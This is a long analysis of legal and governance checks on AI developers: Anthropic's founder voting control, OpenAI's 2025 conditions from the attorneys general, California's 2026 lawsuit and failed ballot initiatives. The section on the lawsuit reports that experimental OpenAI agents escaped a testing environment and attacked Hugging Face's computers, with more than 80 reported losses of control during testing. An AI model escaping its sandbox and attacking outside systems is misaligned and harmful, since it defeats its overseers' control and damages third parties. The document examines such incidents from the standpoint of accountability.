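Anthropic defends the design by arguing that people committed to the mission should be able to resist those who would sacrifice it for money. The company describes the co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It acknowledges that the structure will make it harder to force a merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Suppose Anthropic delayed a model for six months and its shares lost a third of their value. At an ordinary company, an activist fund could buy stock and campaign to replace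 the board with directors who would release the model. The same campaign would fail at Anthropic even if every other outside investor supported it.

On this view, the lack of outside enforcement is partly a strength. Lawsuits are slow, and a court can do little about a bad decision that the board made carefully. Directors who share the mission may avoid making such a decision. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the arrangement could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but objects that it concentrates authority in a small group.

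Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, with the trust taking over only once enough of them have left. Even then, he thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He also thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to how directors would behave in a crisis, since its purpose is to sell shares and avoid lawsuits. His point about the founders' power is harder to answer, because it concerns votes they already hold.

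The Los Angeles Times asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to use the trustees' board majority to correct it. The trustees could act first. But if the founders were united and wrongly overruled them with the employees' support, the remaining checks would be weak, because a stockholder suit has to get past the safe harbor and a securities claim requires a false statement and a loss. The trust is most useful when the founders are undecided or divided, or when the employees would refuse to support them.

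Protecting the board from investors' votes also does not remove commercial pressure. Anthropic has committed nearly $900 billion to computing, and it must pay much of that whether or not it uses the capacity. It needs enormous revenue to do so, which means that even a board safe from activist funds would have to worry about losing customers to a competitor with a newer model. The founders' shares give them a further reason to care about the share price, although their charitable pledges weaken that reason.

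Investors sometimes want more safety. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, which spent years resisting stockholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic's founders may use their votes better, but they can defeat proposals for more safety testing as easily as proposals for less.

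## OpenAI: the attorneys general's conditions of 2025 and California's suit of 2026

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI Group PBC has a parent that a public official supervises, the charity founded in 2015 and now called the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to obtain a stricter duty than Delaware's PBC statute imposes. In 2026 California sued the foundation and the PBC over safety, but under laws that apply to any business.

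### Why the attorneys general had a say

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the charity give up control of the business and run separate projects in health care, education and science. The PBC statute did not require OpenAI to ask a public official first. The attorneys general could intervene because the charity was about to give up control of the business and a right to much of its future profit, both of which it held for the public.

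Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The beneficiaries of an ordinary PBC with the same stated benefit have no such representative. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. In April 2025, nonprofits and labor leaders petitioned him to use this power, arguing that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California and had little contact with Delaware (petition on the San Francisco Foundation's website).

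OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. But five months later it signed an agreement stating that the attorney general has supervisory power.

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened her review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the deal. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it agreed to leave the charity in control. They had a strong bargaining position because they could complicate or even halt the restructuring (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025).

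### Balancing the mission or putting it first

The plan's best-known critic was a coalition called Not For Private Gain, which argued that a PBC's duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests is weaker than a charity's duty to put the mission first. The coalition's members include Page Hedley, the former OpenAI employee, and lawyers at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the nonprofit that discovered xAI's exit from benefit corporation status.

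Suppose OpenAI's safety staff want three more months to test a model, and the delay would cost $5 billion in revenue. A PBC's directors can count the stockholders' loss as a reason to release the model now, but a charity's directors can count the lost revenue only if the money would have served the mission, for example by paying for safety research.

The coalition also objected that the original plan would have left enforcement to stockholders. With no control over the PBC, the charity would have given the attorneys general nothing to supervise there. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares OpenAI's old structure with the first plan and the final result:

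| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| What does the charity control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority stockholder's vote | Safety and security decisions, and the choice of PBC directors |
| What can the attorneys general oversee? | The charity's management of the business | Only the separate charity | The charity's use of its powers, and the agreed conditions |
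| Who governs artificial general intelligence? | The charity | The PBC | The PBC, subject to the powers above |
| What is the charity's financial stake? | About 2%, plus all profits above a cap | Perhaps 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises tenfold |

The two attorneys general set out their conditions in separate documents. Bonta and the charity signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October 2025, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day. The coalition counts 20 concessions across the two documents, and most appear in both.

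### The mission-first duty

Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the charter of OpenAI Group PBC must require directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Delaware's conditions contain the same rule. On every other issue, the directors have the usual duty to balance.

This changes what a plaintiff would have to prove. When directors of an ordinary PBC discuss how much a safety test would cost stockholders, they are doing what the statute requires. At OpenAI Group, minutes of the same discussion could be evidence of a breach. A court wouldn't have to decide whether the board had given the mission enough weight, because the board should not have weighed the stockholders' loss at all.

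Two of the statute's restrictions might also not apply to this duty. The safe harbor protects decisions that involve the statutory balance, and the ownership threshold limits who can sue to enforce that balance. A stockholder could argue that neither applies where the charter forbids balancing. OpenAI would answer that the charter only adjusts the statutory duty, so both still apply. Even if the stockholder won, the ordinary business judgment rule would protect directors who made an honest mistake about what the mission required.

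Another stockholder might attack the clause itself. Section 365(a) requires PBC directors to balance three interests, but on safety and security issues the clause requires them to consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests or any separate interests of the people the company affects. The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a charter to change how a board exercises its powers. It is debatable whether a charter can use that section to override the balancing duty. Jennings's acceptance of the clause helps OpenAI but does not bind a judge.

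The memorandum does not define "safety and security issues", except to include everything the charity's safety committee does. The release of a dangerous model surely qualifies. Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not expressly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying. It is also unclear whether the duty covers OpenAI's contract with the Department of War. A director could consider the revenue if they saw the contract as an ordinary sale, but would have to ignore it if they saw the contract as a safety issue.

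Directors might also bring money back into a safety decision as a means to the mission, by arguing that OpenAI needs revenue to stay ahead of less careful competitors and that a delay would therefore harm humanity. This argument may be sincere and is sometimes correct. But it would let a board reach the same decision as a board that cared about profit, and leave minutes that mention only the mission.

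### The committee that can stop a release

The charity's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The original plan would have removed the charity from these decisions. Under the memorandum, the committee stays with the charity, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over what the PBC does on safety and security. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

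The committee's chair must sit on the charity's board but not on the PBC's. The first chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety.

This power comes much closer than a stockholder suit to what a safety dispute requires, because the committee can act before a release and does not have to show that anyone breached a duty. It also has a right to information that MPower's stockholders had to request. It can refuse to approve a release, whereas Anthropic's trustees could stop one only by persuading or replacing directors.

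Outsiders cannot easily establish the committee's exact powers. The memorandum refers to "current practice" before the restructuring and to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which Not For Private Gain notes is not public. The coalition asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, and doubted that a few part-time directors could oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, says the memorandum requires the foundation to staff and resource the committee properly. The memorandum contains no such requirement, which is a serious omission.

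### Choosing and removing directors

The foundation's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and a power to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes against a removal while it owns 26% of the shares, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. That would be very difficult, but less so if new share issues diluted the foundation's stake. The foundation would still choose the replacement.

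As long as the foundation holds the Class N shares, it must also approve any change to the public benefit in the PBC's charter, any sale of the company and any new shares that carry a vote on directors. The statute would otherwise let OpenAI Group rewrite or abandon its mission with only a majority vote of its stockholders. But the foundation's board can give up the Class N shares, which would end the protections that depend on them.

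Most of the PBC's directors must be independent, which means they cannot be employees or managers or have an interest that "could compromise their judgment". The PBC's board decides who meets this standard. Only independent directors can sit on the board's audit, pay and nominating committees, which keeps Sam Altman off all three.

Critics doubt that the standard means much. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, also runs Sierra, which *OpenAI Report Card* describes as an OpenAI business partner. Adam D'Angelo, another director, holds shares in the chip maker Cerebras, as do Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. According to ArcaMax, the coalition EyesOnOpenAI wrote to Bonta in May 2026 that these holdings were "evidence of self-dealing" and cited a California law on deals in which a charity's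 directors have a financial interest. OpenAI could respond that the business, not the charity, made the deal, and that the law was written for California charities. The holdings do not prove that anyone favored Cerebras, but an outside body would be better placed than the board to decide whether they compromise a director's independence.

### Reports, notices and remedies

The memorandum requires the PBC to publish, at least once a year, a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. This is stricter than Delaware's rule, which requires only a private statement to stockholders every two years. But the memorandum prescribes no objectives, standards or facts, so OpenAI could comply with a report as vague as Larkfield's first version.

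The attorney general gets more information than the public. Members of the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter. OpenAI must also provide "timely information" about its operations and progress before these meetings.

The foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of four changes:

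- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
- a material reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, such as the right to appoint directors;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

An incomplete notice does not start the 21 days, and the foundation must pay for any experts the attorney general hires to examine the proposal. He cannot veto the change, but he can object, negotiate or go to court before it happens. Three weeks is a short time to assess the sale of a trillion-dollar company, however.

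Some clauses add little. The PBC must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the company's legal charter. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious and close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain welcomes this promise but points out that it would have to be in the PBC's legal charter to bind the company. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their separate duties from outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer.

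The agreement has no end date, and neither side can cancel it alone. But a later attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it without asking the nonprofits that campaigned for it.

The agreement sets no penalty for a breach. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, which could presumably order OpenAI to publish a missing report or give an overdue notice, and punish it for disobeying. Damages would be harder to justify, because the state loses no money when OpenAI fails to publish a report. Bonta also agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information. If it had hidden something important, he could argue that he was free to challenge the whole deal, but a judge would be reluctant to reverse a restructuring on which investors had since spent billions of dollars.

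Only the charity and the attorney general are parties to the memorandum. If the PBC fails to do something the memorandum says it "will" do, Bonta's clearest claim is against the charity for failing to make the PBC comply. Delaware's conditions are set out in a statement by Jennings, who would rely on her supervision of the charity to enforce them. She told the Financial Times that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom", according to the coalition's statement.

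### From the attorneys general to the PBC's board

The statute gives attorneys general no power to sue over a PBC's balancing duty. At OpenAI they have an indirect route, because they supervise the foundation, which can sue as a stockholder. Its 26% stake at the restructuring was 13 times the 2% that a stockholder needs to sue a private company. New investors will dilute the stake, but only a very large amount of new stock would bring it below that threshold.

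The weakness is that the foundation's board would make the decision, and nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom the foundation appointed in September 2026, about seven weeks before the memorandum's deadline for a second separate director. If both men concluded that the PBC's board had ignored a serious danger, they would need four more votes to sue or remove its directors, assuming the foundation's board decides by majority. All four votes would have to come from people who sit on the PBC's board.

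These directors must serve the mission at the foundation, but at the PBC they must usually balance it against stockholders' returns. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious people would struggle to keep the roles apart, and that the foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless" if most directors were loyal mainly to the PBC. Having the same directors on both boards does have an advantage, because they know far more about the business than a separate charity's board would. But Kolter's right to attend PBC meetings shows that OpenAI could give foundation directors that information without putting them on the PBC's board.

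The foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI Group, with a stake worth about $130 billion at the restructuring. It can acquire more shares under the warrant if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. The coalition fears that this interest will make the foundation prefer speed to caution. Even a director who cared only about the mission might hesitate to halt a lucrative release, because the foundation would spend the money on charitable work, including $25 billion it has promised for health and for technical protections against AI risks.

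If the foundation does nothing, an attorney general can sue its directors for breaching their duty to the charity. The coalition writes that, in principle, this covers a failure to remove PBC directors who undermine the mission, or a safety committee that lets a dangerous release go ahead for commercial reasons. A court could replace the foundation's directors or order them to act. But an attorney general would have to discover the failure, and judges usually defer to charity directors, too, on difficult questions. The attorney general would also be asking a court, probably after the release, to find that the directors had misjudged a technical risk.

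Jennings and Bonta can each decide not to sue, and no member of the public can make them sue. Both are elected officials with many other responsibilities. Bonta has another reason to hesitate, because the memorandum's first condition was that OpenAI remain in California, and a long fight with the company could put jobs and tax revenue at risk. He sued OpenAI in 2026 anyway, which suggests that this reason was not decisive.

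### Whether the conditions were worth having

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still considered it contrary to the charitable mission. The coalition gave most credit to the mission-first duty, the charity's approval right over safety and its power over the PBC's directors. It found the attorneys general's oversight harder to compare with oversight under the old structure. They now oversee a charity that controls less of the business, but they also have scheduled meetings and can enforce specific promises.

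The judgment depends heavily on the point of comparison. The first plan would have left the charity with almost no power, so keeping any looks good beside it. But under the 2019 structure, the charity had managed the business, held a right to profits above a cap and been promised control of artificial general intelligence, and it lost all three. The coalition especially regretted the last loss, because OpenAI's founders had created a charity to govern that technology for humanity.

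Other critics rejected the compromise. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had asked them to turn down a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. The consumer group argued that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman and then took him back. On this view, the charity's control had already failed once, so there was little reason to rely on it again. The attorneys general could have answered that a case against the plan might take years and could end in OpenAI's favor.

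*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI's first year met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but did not fulfill their purpose. It notes that two finance executives who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards. It also criticizes OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement. The memorandum protects the mission as stated in the charity's certificate of incorporation, so different wording elsewhere would not breach the memorandum. The report card is a campaign document, but its count of directors is easy to check and supports the coalition's earlier concern about overlapping boards.

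### Elon Musk's suit

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, tested whether a private person could enforce its original mission. He sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, and his claim grew to more than $130 billion. Musk had given money to OpenAI as a charity, and a donor generally cannot sue over how a charity uses a gift unless he attached conditions to it, because the law leaves that to the attorney general. Musk claimed that OpenAI had accepted his donations on the understanding that it would remain a charity for the public's benefit. He also owned a competing AI developer, which made him a doubtful representative of the public. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, or whether a donor who sued in time could have enforced it. The case produced evidence that Altman held more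 than $2 billion of stakes in companies that did business with OpenAI, and critics have since used that evidence in their appeals to public officials.

### California sues the foundation and the PBC

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI. He said in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that developers that fail to prevent such attacks "can and should be held legally accountable". On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the Superior Court in San Francisco. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that this was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks.

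One claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it removed safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. It adds that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

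The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. A factory that releases poisonous fumes over a town is a traditional example. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a connected computer, and that this danger outweighs the social value of such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

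The complaint says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", but according to IBTimes UK, that number comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control and does not represent 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

California wants the court to order safer development and testing. It also seeks the return of money that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000 for the two defendants, which is trivial for a company worth more than $1 trillion. The total would be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a Californian. Part of any penalty would come from the foundation, reducing the charitable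 assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The company had called the attack a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Pusateri's complaint about selective enforcement may be fair, but other developers' failures would not show that OpenAI's testing was safe.

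The case is at an early stage, with no known ruling on the claims. In late November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter.

### Why the suit does not start from the 2025 conditions

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions of California's Civil Code. Its introduction accuses OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety but mentions neither the memorandum nor the duties of a PBC's directors. Yet the accusation closely resembles what the mission-first duty forbids. The memorandum also sends disputes to the same court, so Bonta could have added a claim under it.

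California's attorney general may have had good reasons not to allege a breach of the mission-first duty. That duty applies to directors, while engineers and managers probably made most decisions about the testing environment. To prove a breach, California would need to show what the directors knew and whether they considered stockholders' interests. A consumer protection claim can be based on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. It also carries penalties, unlike the memorandum.

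California also seems to have had trouble getting information from OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts and other public information, plus a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. If California's account is accurate, the quarterly meetings and "timely information" promised in the memorandum did not give Bonta's office what it needed to understand the incidents. The safety committee may have been no better informed, and it can't stop an escape that the company's own monitoring has missed.

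The 2025 conditions could still become relevant. California may obtain board minutes as the case proceeds, and the memorandum reserves all of the attorney general's other rights. If the minutes showed directors approving weaker safeguards to save money, Bonta could bring a separate claim that the foundation had failed to enforce the mission-first duty.

### What consumer protection law can reach

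Bonta had named this route before he approved the restructuring. In September 2025 he and Jennings wrote to OpenAI after two cases in which people died following long conversations with ChatGPT. "All consumer protection laws apply," he told The San Francisco Standard, along with antitrust and criminal law. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General's Office sued the foundation and the PBC under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. By November at least eight states were suing over harm they attributed to ChatGPT, the Associated Press reported.

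An attorney general can use these laws without owning stock, getting past the PBC safe harbor or supervising a charity. The laws also still apply to a company that gives up PBC status. Bonta could bring the same claims against Anthropic, even though he has no authority over its trust. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies in October 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

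But consumer protection law does not require a company to pursue a public benefit. OpenAI Group could end its help for public health projects, or spend heavily on lobbying against safety rules, without deceiving a customer or creating a nuisance. If its directors announced that they would put profit first in every decision that did not involve safety, they might breach the balancing duty, but a state would have difficulty calling the announcement misleading.

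Deception claims can also discourage companies from making useful promises. California's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, so another developer's lawyers may advise it to say less about both. SB 53 limits this response by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. The nuisance claim limits it further because it depends on the danger a company creates, not on what it has promised. Nuisance is therefore the more powerful claim if it succeeds, but its success is less certain because a judge would have to apply a doctrine developed for problems like blocked roads and polluted air to a company's software testing.

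## California's failed initiative for a commission over public benefit AI companies

California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws that apply to any business. Almost a year before Bonta filed it, Alexander Oldham, a San Francisco Bay Area resident, proposed a law that would have let the state supervise an AI developer's mission directly. He submitted it as the "California Public Benefit AI Accountability Act", according to ArcaMax, and state officials numbered it Initiative 25-0033. Californians can put a proposed law to a statewide vote if they collect enough signatures. Oldham withdrew his proposal before that stage, so neither voters nor judges considered it. It would have given a public body most of the powers that Delaware's statute gives only to large stockholders.

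### Plans that need approval

California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, reviews proposed initiatives before they circulate. According to its review, *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), the initiative would have created a seven-member California Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission within the state's Department of Justice. The department could have used the commission's powers until the commission was ready to work.

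The initiative would have required each company under the commission to submit a public benefit plan for approval. The plan was to explain how the company would keep its commitments to the public, make its AI systems safe, and keep them under human oversight. It was also to address the company's governance and the concentration of power.

Larkfield, the imaginary developer with a vague benefit statement and a measurable one, could not have relied on the vague one, "We aim to build safe AI and share its benefits widely." That statement satisfies a board that sets its own objectives, but a commission could have rejected it and asked for test results and dates. An approved plan would also have given a court a firmer standard than the good of humanity, because whether Larkfield gave outside testers 30 days with a model is a question of fact.

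The commission would have held a public competition every year for better ways to meet the same aims, and compared the companies' plans. A university group might have proposed 60 days of outside testing and pointed to a developer that already allowed it. The commission could then have asked Larkfield why it offered only 30. The competition would have given people without stock a way to influence the mission. But a rival company could have entered a proposal designed to slow Larkfield down, and the commissioners would have needed enough technical knowledge to recognize it.

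The commission could also have overseen some governance practices and large financial transactions, carried out audits, and issued binding directives and emergency orders. According to the California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), the official summary for the petition, companies would also have had to help workers displaced by AI and get approval before "substantially expanding AI system capabilities".

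Like OpenAI's safety committee, the commission could have stopped a model such as Larkfield's before its release, and an audit could have uncovered the nine-day safety test. The drawback is that seven appointees would have overruled boards on questions that divide sensible experts. Commissioners with the required expertise would probably have judged a biological risk better than a court. They could still have been wrong, and a mistaken refusal might have delayed a model that helped develop vaccines.

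### The cost to a company with $10 billion in revenue

The initiative would have set the commission's yearly assessment at 1% to 2% of a company's California revenue. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $2 billion of it from California, would have paid $20 million to $40 million a year. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, so one company of this size might have paid for most of it.

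Civil penalties would have started at 5% of annual gross revenue and risen to as much as 100% if a company left a violation uncorrected for long enough. The analyst's report describes the assessment as limited to California revenue but mentions no such limit for the penalties. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue, including $2 billion from California, would therefore have faced $500 million for an initial violation and up to $10 billion for a persistent one. If a court had counted only California revenue, the range would still have been $100 million to $2 billion. SB 53, California's safety disclosure law, allows at most $1 million per violation.

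Executives who knowingly caused or permitted violations could have faced personal penalties of up to $10 million per violation. The usual clause limiting personal liability in a Delaware charter would not have protected them, because it covers only what directors and officers owe the company and its stockholders. Some willful misconduct, such as expanding a model's capabilities without authorization or obstructing an investigation, would have been a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $10 million or twice the financial gain. An unauthorized release that earned $30 million could have led to a $60 million fine.

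Penalties that grow over time give a company a reason to fix the problem, but the starting rate was very high. If a late plan had counted as an initial violation, the company would have owed $500 million for missing a deadline, and its lawyers would have invoked the US Constitution's ban on excessive fines. At 100% of revenue, the penalty would have ruined most companies and left creditors or a buyer with their models, so a commission that cared about the mission would have hesitated to impose it.

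On the same day, Oldham filed a second proposal, Initiative 25-0034, for a separate commission over large AI developers of any corporate form. He amended it in January 2026, and his *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (2026) was milder in most respects. For the same company, the two would have compared as follows:

| | 25-0033: public benefit AI companies | 25-0034: large AI developers of any form |
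|---|---|---|
| Yearly assessment | $20 million to $40 million | Up to $10 million |
| Largest civil penalty | $10 billion | $400 million, if the violation lasted a year |
| Largest civil penalty for an executive | $10 million per violation | $1 million per violation, plus pay received during it |
| Longest prison sentence | Five years | Six years |
| What private plaintiffs could win | Damages between a set minimum and maximum, among other remedies | Court orders and legal fees |

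The two initiatives differed most clearly on private lawsuits. Initiative 25-0033 would have let a broad group of individuals sue for damages, with a guaranteed minimum if they won. That would have closed Delaware's standing gap, but it would also have attracted lawyers looking for a settlement. Under 25-0034, California residents, a developer's employees and public-interest organizations could have sued over continuing violations, but only after giving the company notice and 30 days to correct them. They could not have won damages, so people who only wanted money would have had no reason to sue, though a group worried about a dangerous model still would have.

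### Which companies the initiative covered

The two official descriptions of 25-0033 differ on which companies it would have regulated, and neither quotes the initiative's definition. The attorney general's summary describes AI companies that "were incorporated" as PBCs or nonprofits "under California law". Read literally, this excludes Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which are Delaware companies. OpenAI's choice of Delaware was public long before Oldham filed, and the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the company's plan to become "a Delaware public benefit corporation".

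The literal reading might also have left the commission with no major AI developer to regulate, if it covered only companies with the exact status of "public benefit corporation" under California law. The state's for-profit form is a "benefit corporation", and "public benefit corporation" is part of the statutory name of a type of nonprofit.

The Legislative Analyst's Office gives a more plausible account. It describes a narrow group of large AI companies that meet thresholds for spending on computing, "California nexus", and public benefit or nonprofit status. A nexus is a connection with the state, such as offices, staff or customers. Testing for one would have little point if every covered company had to be incorporated in California.

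The commission's expected funding also implies that it would have regulated companies like Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The analyst expected assessments to cover costs of roughly $20 million or more. Even at the top rate of 2%, raising $20 million would have required the companies under the commission to have $1 billion in combined California revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI Group were very probably the main targets, while Meta and Google DeepMind would have been exempt as ordinary for-profit businesses.

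The companies could still have used the attorney general's wording in court as evidence that petition signers thought they were regulating California corporations. Anthropic could also have objected that a commission overseeing its governance interfered in matters the internal affairs rule leaves to Delaware. The objection would have been strongest against an order about the board's composition and much weaker against an audit of safety tests in San Francisco. The analyst warned that the initiative's effects depended on how much of it was valid under state and federal law.

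### Three weeks in circulation

Oldham filed the initiative on 1 December 2025, and the state cleared him to collect signatures on 4 February 2026. He needed 546,651 signatures, 5% of the votes cast for governor in 2022, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2026). The legal deadline for submitting them was 3 August, but to reach the 3 November ballot, the initiative needed verified signatures by 25 June. State officials suggested submitting them by 17 April if only a sample needed checking.

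That left about ten weeks, which would have required collecting some 7,600 signatures a day. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* puts the average cost of a California signature drive in 2024 at $15.08 per required signature. At that rate, Oldham would have needed about $8.2 million before spending anything to persuade voters.

He withdrew the initiative on 26 February, 22 days after clearance. The state's notice, *Withdrawal of 2010, Related to Artificial Intelligence* (Hackeling, 2026), gives no reason. A second notice, *Withdrawal of 2011, Related to Artificial Intelligence Worker Protection* (Hackeling, 2026), announced the withdrawal of 25-0034 on the same day.

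Oldham, who had no experience of political campaigns, said OpenAI had pressured him into dropping the proposals after it emerged that he was the stepbrother of a senior Anthropic employee, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026). He said he had written them himself, with legal help from chatbots. The family connection is weak evidence that Anthropic was behind the proposals, since 25-0033 would probably have imposed the same assessment and penalties on Anthropic as on OpenAI.

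On 5 December, OpenAI had filed its own initiative, on chatbots and children. It included a clause that would cancel any other AI safety measure on the ballot that received fewer votes, so it might have voided Oldham's if both had passed. A rival initiative from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had a similar clause.

An initiative needs millions of dollars and an organization prepared for opposition from the companies the measure would regulate, so the withdrawal is very little evidence of whether Californians wanted such a commission.

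### The initiative on nonprofit conversions

Poornima Ramarao filed a related proposal, Initiative 25-0032, on the same day as Oldham's. Her son, Suchir Balaji, was a former OpenAI employee who died in November 2024, and she worked with the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. Her first version would have created a board that could reverse a nonprofit's conversion to a for-profit company, including conversions since 1 January 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *California Oversight of Nonprofit Scientific and Technological Research Organizations Initiative (2026)*. It would also have attached a "charitable encumbrance" to the nonprofit's assets, requiring later owners to use them for their original purpose. The California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0032A1* (2026), which summarizes the amended version, describes a seven-member Charitable Trust Oversight Board. The board would have regulated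 certain research nonprofits that had converted or moved charitable assets into a for-profit company, and the for-profit companies themselves. A nonprofit controlling such a company would have had to appoint independent directors and put public benefit ahead of profit. Developers of advanced AI would have needed the board's approval before materially expanding their technology's capabilities. This design closely fits OpenAI but does not apply to Anthropic, because Anthropic never held charitable assets. The state cleared the initiative for signature gathering on 4 February 2026, but it is unclear how far the campaign got.

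### The objection to rules for PBCs alone

Initiative 25-0033 would have put companies that promised a public benefit at a disadvantage. If Larkfield and an ordinary corporation sold equally powerful models to the same customers, only Larkfield would have had to pay the assessment, wait for approval before releasing a new model and risk losing a year's revenue. Its competitor could have released a new model at once because it had never promised a public benefit.

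It could also have left fewer companies with a mission to enforce. Larkfield would have had a strong reason to drop its PBC status, which Delaware makes easy. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, a vote to do so would have saved at least $20 million a year and removed the threat of a $10 billion penalty. xAI had given up its benefit corporation status without any such incentive. New companies would have had even less reason to adopt the form.

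OpenAI Group, which already had the most outside supervision, would have found it hardest to leave the commission's oversight. It would have needed the OpenAI Foundation's approval to drop its mission, and the foundation is itself a nonprofit, which was another ground for coverage. Anthropic could have left if its board and co-founders agreed.

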